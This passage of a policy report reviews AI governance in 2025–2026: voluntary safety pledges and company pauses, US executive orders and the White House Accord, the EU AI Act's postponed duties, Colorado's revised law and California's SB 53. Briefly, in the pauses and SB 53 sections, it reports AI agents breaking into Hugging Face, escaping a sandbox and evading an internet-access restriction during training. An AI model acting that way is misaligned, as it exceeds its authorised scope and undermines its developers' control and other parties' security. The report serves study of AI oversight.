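In Anthropic's defence, it changed its policy openly, and a promise it expected to break under pressure wouldn't have protected anyone. But it had signed the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and that commitment has no exception for competition. Anthropic could argue that its new thresholds satisfy the Seoul text. Nobody has the authority to decide whether they do, which is a weakness of the Seoul commitments more than of Anthropic's policy.

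### The pauses of summer 2026

Within months, companies did stop some of their work while their rivals carried on. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

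OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. It announced a pause in other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

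These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. Shelving a finished model is probably the strongest example, since OpenAI gave up revenue and let competitors catch up. But the companies paused after something had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's old policy was supposed to trigger a pause beforehand. Each company also decided what to stop and when to restart, and outsiders had few ways to check. The August pauses were also brief, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run.

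The pauses were also not entirely voluntary. The EU's AI Office was already asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and an agent that breaks into other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits and worries the developer's customers. The chemical industry's promises also worked better against accidents than against pollution, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop because its model might help someone else build a weapon.

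### A federal review that nobody outside can read

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he rejected on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.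 The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

The order covers only part of the testing duty. Its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help with a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order. The access period comes just before release, which is too late for an incident during internal testing like the one in July. Developers can also decline to take part. The order bars reading its framework as authority for mandatory licensing, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

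The administration finalised the framework in August but hadn't released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covered and whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments. Wang and colleagues could compare companies' conduct with a public text, but an auditor of this framework has neither the text nor the test results.

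Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes it as voluntary "in name only". Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the government used the system within weeks to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. But the framework wasn't final until August, so the government's leverage in those weeks probably came from something else, most likely export controls, which it used against Anthropic's models on 12 June, ten days after the order. A company that has seen this happen to a rival may feel unable to refuse a voluntary review.

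In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the framework imposes no formal obligation, and outsiders can't judge its precision. But the government may have considerable informal power over a release. If so, companies bear some of the burden of a licence without published criteria or a right of appeal.

### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing down AI development. He committed Anthropic to the essay's first step, having evaluators from outside organisations work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

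Embedded evaluators could watch internal tests as they happen, which is more than the executive order offers. But the company lets them in and can normally dismiss them. The promise's value depends on what the evaluators may see, whether they can publish it, and whether they can raise the alarm against the company's wishes. Guaranteeing these rights would take something like a statute rather than an announcement.

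The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it fits on one page. Each company promised four layers of control:

- Monitoring of its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to get into other systems.
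- An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They will meet to develop standards instead.

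The external auditor is the most significant promise, because Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had offered almost nothing of the kind in their frameworks. But under the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. The auditor could therefore give a clean report to a company that sets weak controls and applies them faithfully, much as outside reviewers could under Anthropic's earlier framework.

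By early December the signatories had agreed on deadlines. They met federal officials on 3 December, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes what the White House said afterwards. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance by then.

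Two months after the signing, most of the Accord was still a plan. That seems reasonable for large companies setting up new audits, and a statute would probably have taken longer to produce anything. But the Accord doesn't penalise companies that miss a date. Reuters' report doesn't mention embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI have kept that separate promise.

### Did pledges prepare, delay or replace the law?

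Safety frameworks are the best evidence that voluntary pledges made it easier to pass laws. Anthropic wrote a framework voluntarily, the Seoul signatories promised to do the same, and California's SB 53 then made publishing one a legal duty. Legislators could copy what a dozen companies already did, which made it hard for those companies to call the duty unworkable. It is less clear that the pledges made it easier to pass rules on conduct. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any American legislature had made it law.

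Pledges can also become binding without a new statute. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) compares two earlier voluntary federal schemes in the US. The first was a cybersecurity framework that NIST, the federal standards agency, published in 2014. Officials aligned federal agencies' annual audits with it in 2016, and a year later President Trump ordered the agencies to use it. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their IT budgets. The framework then spread to government contractors, and states such as Ohio gave companies that followed it a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

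The second was President Obama's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which he said he wanted Congress to put into law. Industry called the 2015 draft bill a burden on innovation, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and nobody in Congress introduced it. Liu argues that the government could require its own agencies and suppliers to follow the cybersecurity framework, but had no similar leverage over how private companies used data.

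Liu thinks the government's position as a large customer gives it leverage over AI companies. It could, for instance, make the review under Executive Order 14409 a condition of federal contracts. This might work for companies that want to sell to the government, but the cybersecurity framework, which is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure, shows the limits of this approach. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order's benchmark as scaffolding for a future mandatory regime. Officials who run the benchmark will learn to test models, but while it remains classified, independent auditors can't learn from it and legislators can't easily use it to write a public standard.

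The claim that pledges delayed the law has weaker support. It is plausible, because Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments that voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation, and the White House pledges were meant to last until regulation arrived. More than three years later, Congress still hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI safety. But Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law over a much longer period, so the pledges aren't needed to explain its inaction on AI. Nor did they stop President Biden from issuing an executive order with mandatory requirements three months after the first pledges, or the EU and California from legislating while the pledges were in effect.

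The Accord may be a better test. Almost every leading American developer signed it, and Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect under that condition. It also came just as several companies and many legislators were asking for a law. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to put the four steps into law as the technology develops. If Congress takes up a bill in 2027, it is too early to tell whether the Accord will help supporters, who could say that the industry has already agreed to the bill's contents, or opponents, who could say that the law is no longer needed.

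Pledges did replace law for a time, but only at the federal level in the United States. Wang and colleagues note that the pledges stayed in place after Trump rescinded Biden's order, though this was a modest achievement because they had no penalties to repeal and no office to close. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) described companies' voluntary commitments as the governance in operation for the most capable AI systems, and as the weakest design of the six arrangements it compared. Rost made the ratings alone. The description also overstates how much depended on pledges in the EU and California, which had legal duties in force by then. Even at the federal level, pledges did not fully replace law, since in June the administration resorted to export controls days after ordering a voluntary review.

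## AI rules that were revoked, repealed or postponed

Three of the first binding rules that governments wrote for AI didn't survive in their original form. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. The rules failed for different reasons, though opponents of early mandates can cite all three. The European and Colorado rules deal mostly with ordinary systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so they are better evidence of what happens to AI mandates in general than of how frontier developers react to a testing duty.

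### Why the EU's high-risk duties depended on other institutions

The AI Act treats two kinds of system as high-risk. Stand-alone systems count if they serve a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit checks or law enforcement. AI inside a product can count if EU safety law already covers that product, as with medical devices, toys and lifts.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells hiring software must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, document how the system works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also be appropriately accurate, but the Act doesn't define how accurate that is. Harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill in such details. Authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows a standard the Commission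 has endorsed. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to convince an authority without an agreed measure of compliance, which is risky for any company and probably unaffordable for a small one.

Some systems also need an outside assessor, which a national authority must first approve. Providers of most stand-alone systems check their own compliance, but providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can do this only if they have followed harmonised standards. Late standards therefore also create more work for assessors. AI in products goes through the assessment required by the product's own safety law, which for many medical devices involves an outside body.

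The standards bodies, most member states and the Commission all missed deadlines. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards by 30 April 2025, which would have given companies fifteen months to prepare before the duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, after the duties were due to apply. Most member states were at least seven months late in notifying the Commission of a contact point. The Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

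If standards are late, the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which have much the same legal effect. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, list common specifications among the things that were delayed. So the Commission was partly responsible for the delays that justified the postponement it proposed.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

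The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed that the duties start after the Commission formally decided that companies had adequate standards, specifications or guidelines to help them comply. The law firm Kennedys notes in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the availability of a standard would not have been enough without this decision. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after the decision, and AI in products twelve months after it. If the Commission never made the decision, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

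Companies couldn't have known when those six or twelve months would begin. CADE Project's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this a moving target because the Commission could have started the period early. Two days after the proposal came out, SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that a law meant to simplify the rules might complicate them.

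Member states had the same worry. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed but wanted the Commission's guidance on the requirements at least six months before they applied. The Council and Parliament both made the Commission's two latest possible dates the fixed dates, which gave stand-alone systems sixteen extra months and AI in products twelve.

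Legislators had to get the amendment into force by 2 August 2026, or the original date would apply. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators missed a deal expected in late April because they disagreed about products that EU safety law already covers. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In March, Parliament had adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with only 23 abstentions. The final regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

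### The campaign for delay and the objections to it

Industry had asked for a delay months before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 more than forty chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, whose report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, said the high-risk rules should wait until their drawbacks were better understood. The Commission proposed the delay two months later.

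Business groups disagreed about the form of the delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place, and that SME United, which represents small firms, also wanted a link to standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that ended up in the law. Those were already the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so their adoption isn't much evidence of CCIA's influence.

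Civil society organisations and trade unions wanted the Act left alone. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the proposal went far beyond targeted changes, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the wider package an unprecedented attack on digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) supported making the Act easier to apply but said this must not weaken fundamental rights. According to Mondaq, they also asked legislators to consider keeping the original start date for some duties.

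That last suggestion deserved more attention. A company can keep logs and write documentation without a finished standard, though it might have to redo some of the work later. It is much harder to prove an "appropriate" level of accuracy before anyone has agreed how to measure it. Legislators could have let the easier duties take effect in 2026, but they postponed all of them.

The Commission hadn't compared such options in an impact assessment, arguing that its changes were technical and left no alternatives worth testing. Yet by March 2026 both the Council and Parliament had chosen an alternative, the fixed dates.

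The Commission's proposal went beyond adjusting for late standards. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year, including €68 million to €204 million from the change of dates. Just over half of the maximum, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understood AI, a duty that had applied since February 2025 and didn't need a standard.

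Critics won back some of the content of the duties but had less success with the dates. The final law still requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, though no longer to ensure a sufficient level. The Commission had also wanted to let a company skip registration if it decided that its system wasn't high-risk despite being used in a sensitive area. Civil society groups objected that outsiders would then have no record of companies exempting themselves, and legislators kept a simpler form of registration.

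### Which kind of start date is better?

The legislators chose fixed dates so that companies could plan, but the conditional start might have brought the duties in a few months sooner. If CEN and CENELEC had delivered the standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission had made its decision in early January 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems such as hiring software would have started in July 2027, five months earlier than they will now. The rules for products would have started about seven months earlier. If the Commission had decided after the beginning of June 2027, the fixed date for stand-alone systems would have come first anyway.

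A conditional start without a final date would have been much riskier. Many of the experts who write technical standards work for the companies that will have to follow them. If the duties can't begin until the standards are finished, those companies gain from working slowly. Member states that don't want to enforce the rules could likewise delay naming an authority. The Commission's final dates removed most of this incentive. The versions that the telecoms companies and SME United wanted might have restored it if they had no deadline.

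Conditions can also make companies act faster. The condition attached to the American air-bag rule led carmakers to lobby for seat-belt laws. A condition in AI rules could work similarly if companies lost something by delaying. For example, it could require a company to pay for an outside assessment until the standard was ready.

A fixed date puts pressure on standard-setters only if people expect it to hold, and the EU has now moved this one. Under the new law, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, but it faces no consequences if it doesn't. Denmark's request for guidance six months ahead was only partly met. Guidelines for AI in products are due a year before those duties start, but guidance on monitoring systems after their sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the start date for stand-alone systems.

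The postponement will also have effects after 2027. The European Union's regulation clarified that a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Every month of delay lets more systems onto the market under this exemption. Many will eventually lose the exemption because software changes often. But a company now has a reason to release a system before December 2027 and then avoid major updates, including some that might make it safer.

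### How much of the EU delay was backlash?

The standards would have been late even without opposition. CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline before the chief executives published their letter, mostly because the subject was difficult and agreement was slow to reach. By the definition used here, the delay was a readiness failure.

A lack of readiness doesn't explain why legislators delayed everything for so long. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries the Council's announcement of its final approval, places the law in the EU's wider campaign to cut regulation and become more competitive. If the standards had arrived on time, the same companies would still have asked for a pause, and they might have got one. The late standards gave them an argument that supporters of the Act found hard to reject.

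Other changes revised the rules on their merits. The old definition of a "safety component" could have put a product's convenience features under the strictest rules, and the new one covers only AI whose failure could endanger people or property. The changes also took machinery out of the Act's direct scope after industry complained of overlapping rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028, and what it writes will determine whether that change was a revision or a retreat.

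The law also strengthened the regulator, which a successful backlash wouldn't normally do. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes new powers for the AI Office to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties for continuing violations, and notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. So the postponement was mainly due to a lack of readiness, though industry lobbying made it broader and probably longer.

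### Colorado passes a law its governor doubts

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact.

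Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law in May 2024 but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime". He promised in a public letter almost immediately to change it, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, and the attorney general, who was supposed to enforce the law, also signed the letter. This gave companies little reason to spend money on complying and a strong reason to lobby.

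Businesses and consumer advocates failed to agree on amendments during the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August. Legislators then postponed the start date from February 2026 to the end of June to give themselves more time.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department supported the challenge as part of a wider federal campaign against state AI rules. Colorado's attorney general soon joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes the order. The pause covers violations up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and it also applies to any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. If the court still hasn't ruled when the new law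 takes effect, companies could violate it for a while without facing enforcement by the state.

### What SB 26-189 removed and kept

By then a working group that Polis had set up was close to a new text. Its members came from technology companies, other businesses, labour and the legal profession. The legislature passed their framework as SB 26-189 in less than two weeks with few changes, so the main bargaining took place in the working group. The Senate vote was 34 to 1. The House vote was 57 to 6 according to The Colorado Sun and 56 to 7 according to Colorado Politics' *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado* (2026). Polis signed the bill on 14 May.

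| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess each system's impact | Yes | No |
| Notify the attorney general of discrimination | Yes | No |
| Give business customers technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people that AI will help make the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
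| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Colorado's 2024 law tried to prevent the use of biased systems. The 2026 law mostly helps people after they have received an unfavourable decision. An applicant rejected by hiring software can find out that it played a part, correct the data and ask a person to review the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it and can't simply accept the system's recommendation. But applicants see only their own decisions, and discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of them. Companies no longer have to make that comparison under the 2026 law. The state's older anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the 2026 law divides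 liability under them between a system's developer and its user according to fault.

Both sides cautiously praised the result. The Colorado Technology Association called it a more workable compromise, and an alliance of unions and consumer groups called it a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it because some regulation was better than none, but said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people. Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that the original had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

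### Was Colorado a backlash?

Colorado legislators postponed the 2024 law's start date because they hadn't agreed on what the law should require. A lack of readiness explains very little of the delay, since the attorney general's office already enforced consumer law and companies could use existing frameworks for managing AI risks, to which the 2024 law gave legal weight. Lack of readiness is a greater risk for the new law, which requires the attorney general to finish detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. Those rules will set out what companies must tell people after an unfavourable decision, so companies may have no time to prepare.

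The case that this was revision on the merits is stronger. Polis named a defect at the start, and people from labour and the legal profession helped write the replacement. Its clearer definitions fix real problems, for instance by excluding spell-checkers and ordinary databases, so a company can tell more easily whether the law covers it. But a narrower definition would have been enough to fix those problems. The legislature also dropped the duties to look for and prevent discrimination, which were the main purpose of the 2024 law.

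Under the wider definition, the replacement of the old law was mostly backlash, although it went almost entirely through ordinary channels. The near-unanimous vote is consistent with this, because supporters of the old law may have accepted the new text only because they expected to do worse by refusing it. While they negotiated, a court was holding up enforcement, the federal government opposed them and their own governor wanted changes.

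Rodriguez's remark fits Snyder's view that a law needs a coalition before it can last, but we can't tell whether waiting would have produced a stronger coalition in Colorado. The 2024 law gave unions and consumer groups something to bargain with, and without it the state might not have the 2026 law either. Rodriguez said no other state had passed such legislation.

### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty

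President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, but it also required companies developing sufficiently powerful models to tell the government how they trained the models, how they protected the weights, and what their red-team tests found. This requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well.

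The order's testing duty was a disclosure rule, since it didn't set a safety standard that a model had to pass. Few if any models had crossed the general threshold when Biden signed the order, so he was also trying to have the rule ready before the systems it was meant for were built.

Congress hadn't passed a law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have used the Act to direct production in emergencies, and it also lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. Supporters thought a model able to help with weapons or cyberattacks was obviously a national defence matter. Critics replied that Congress had passed the Act with goods like steel and ammunition in mind, and had never agreed to routine supervision of software. No court decided whether the Act could be used this way.

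The Commerce Department began requiring reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent regulation requiring developers to report every quarter, but it hadn't finalized it when Biden left office. A final regulation might have lasted a little longer, because the next administration would normally have had to repeal it separately.

In their 2024 platform, Republicans called Biden's executive order on AI dangerous, said it promoted left-wing ideas, and promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later, he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and undo whatever conflicted with his new policy of American dominance in AI.

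Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI was the clearest backlash of the three. The administration didn't cite a missing institution as its reason, and it didn't replace the reporting duty with a better one. Republicans attacked the order as a whole, including its provisions on civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI, rather than the reporting duty in particular. A narrower order might have attracted less hostility, but an incoming president could still have revoked it without Congress. In June 2026, less than a year and a half after ending the duty, Trump ordered his own voluntary review of frontier models.

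### What happened to the AI Safety Institute

Biden's Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after the order and placed it inside the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release. The institute tested several of these models with its British counterpart.

The institute had not been established by statute. Bills to do so were before Congress in 2024, and in October a group of companies and nonprofits, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to pass one by the end of the year, but it did not. The institute's first director left soon after Trump took office, and for several months it was unclear whether the institute would continue.

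In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that people had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's new tasks included resisting burdensome foreign rules on American companies. But it remained the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and still checked models for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It later published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

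Much of the institute's technical work outlasted the order. Companies supported the institute, which gave them expert testing and a single point of contact, and the new administration could use its work in the competition with China. The comparison supports Leicht's prediction that an institute without powers would make fewer enemies than a mandate. It is less encouraging about independence, because the administration changed the institute's priorities as well as its name.

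### What survived each reversal

| | EU high-risk duties | Colorado's 2024 law | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for the reversal | Lack of readiness, with lobbying for a longer delay | Backlash through negotiation and a lawsuit, with some revision | Backlash after a change of government |
| What it took to reverse it | Agreement between Parliament and the member states, eight months after the proposal | Two years of talks, then a vote in both chambers | One signature |
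| Had companies had to obey it? | No | No | Partly, for about a year |
| What survived | Nearly all the duties, on later dates | Notices, explanations and the right to human review | The testing institute, with a new name and mission |
| What was lost | At least a year of protection, and coverage of unchanged older systems | Duties to look for and prevent discrimination | Compulsory reports from developers |

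More of a rule survived where it was harder to undo. Changing the EU AI Act required Parliament and the Council to agree on a new text, and the old dates would have applied if they hadn't. Opponents therefore had to offer something the Act's supporters would accept, and the two institutions used the negotiations to add new prohibitions. In Washington, nobody had to bargain with the executive order's supporters to revoke it. But the leaders of these governments also differed in how much they disliked the rules, and a hostile majority in Brussels could have removed much more, so legal form may explain only part of the difference.

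Light duties didn't reliably outlast heavy ones. Colorado kept its duties to inform people and dropped its duties to prevent harm, as supporters of starting with disclosure would expect. But the federal duty was also a disclosure duty, and it was revoked on the first day of a new presidency. This may be because Colorado's notices went to people who had unions and consumer groups to bargain for them, while the federal reports went to officials and the public never saw them.

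The EU's rules could change again. If the standards aren't ready by December 2027, legislators will have to choose between letting the duties apply without them and postponing the duties again. The last postponement took eight months to pass, so the Commission would probably have to propose the next one by about April 2027.

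## AI safety laws that took effect

Other early AI laws have survived and now apply. Their survival is weak evidence that they work, because companies can ignore a law or produce every document it requires without becoming safer. It therefore also matters whether companies comply on paper and whether they behave more safely as a result. There is less evidence about compliance than about survival, and even less about safety.

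### Two California bills by the same author

California offers an unusually close comparison between a bill that failed and one that succeeded. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year later. Both were meant to prevent catastrophes, and both covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main differences, many of which FPF's *California’s SB 53* describes, were these:

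| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess whether the model could cause a critical harm before using or releasing it | Publish summaries of risk assessments, with no particular test required |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Audits | Every year, by an independent auditor | None required |
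| Safety framework | In place before training, with a redacted copy published | Published and reviewed every year, with redactions allowed |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care against critical harm | No new duty of care |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

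Under SB 1047, the developer of a model whose computing power cost $200 million could have faced a penalty of $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by making a large developer's own promises enforceable. The developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But the developer chooses what to promise, since the law prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. So nothing in SB 53 stopped Anthropic in February 2026, two months after the law took effect, from dropping its general promise to pause.

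The law also protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California already protected employees who report violations of law, and that this covers breaches of SB 53 because its duties are binding. Someone who reveals a broken voluntary pledge may have no such protection. Late amendments reduced the number of people eligible for SB 53's new protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

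### The working group and the people who changed sides

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government would gain ways to check their claims. The report didn't endorse any bill, but Wiener revised SB 53 to follow it more closely.

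The revisions turned some of SB 1047's mandates into requirements to disclose information. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In one version of SB 53, an amendment described by the California Assembly required them only to say whether they could. The final law had no shutdown mandate. Earlier drafts also let the attorney general update the definitions of who was covered. The final version lets a state department recommend updates, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them, so in Abbott and colleagues' terms legislators delegated less.

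Several critics of SB 1047 liked SB 53, including the investor Martin Casado, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and the former White House adviser Dean Ball (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified approval, was the only major developer to support SB 53 openly. OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. OpenAI changed its position after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and asked for SB 53 to be strengthened.

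### Better order or weaker content?

One explanation for SB 53's success is that California gathered evidence before passing the law. Newsom had complained in 2024 that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and the working group provided one. It also gave both sides a text to negotiate over that neither had written. The other explanation is that SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53.

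SB 1047 had also passed both chambers, so the legislature was already willing to act in 2024. It was Newsom who changed his mind. If Wiener had sent him the same bill again in 2025, the working group's report would probably not have saved it, because the industry had fought its audits, shutdown requirement and duty of care. Newsom might well have signed SB 53 in 2024 without any working group. Nobody can know, but this reasoning suggests that SB 53's weaker content mattered more than having the report come first.

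New York's experience supports the same conclusion. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 without an expert group like California's. According to FPF, the bill as passed banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The signed law still gives developers just 72 hours to report an incident, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, New York had California's law to copy by the time the amendments were negotiated.

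The working group may have mattered more in shaping what the weaker bill contained, since a bill cut down by lobbyists alone might not have included incident reports or whistleblower protection. Even so, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of event SB 53's drafters had in mind, but OpenAI didn't have to report it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a developer must report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. The law also excludes safety evaluations of the sort OpenAI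 was running.

Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The bill's reporting duty plausibly would have applied, since it counted a model acting on its own, in ways no user had requested, as a reportable incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in, because its audits were annual and an auditor could have approved OpenAI's procedures months before the agents found a flaw that nobody knew about.

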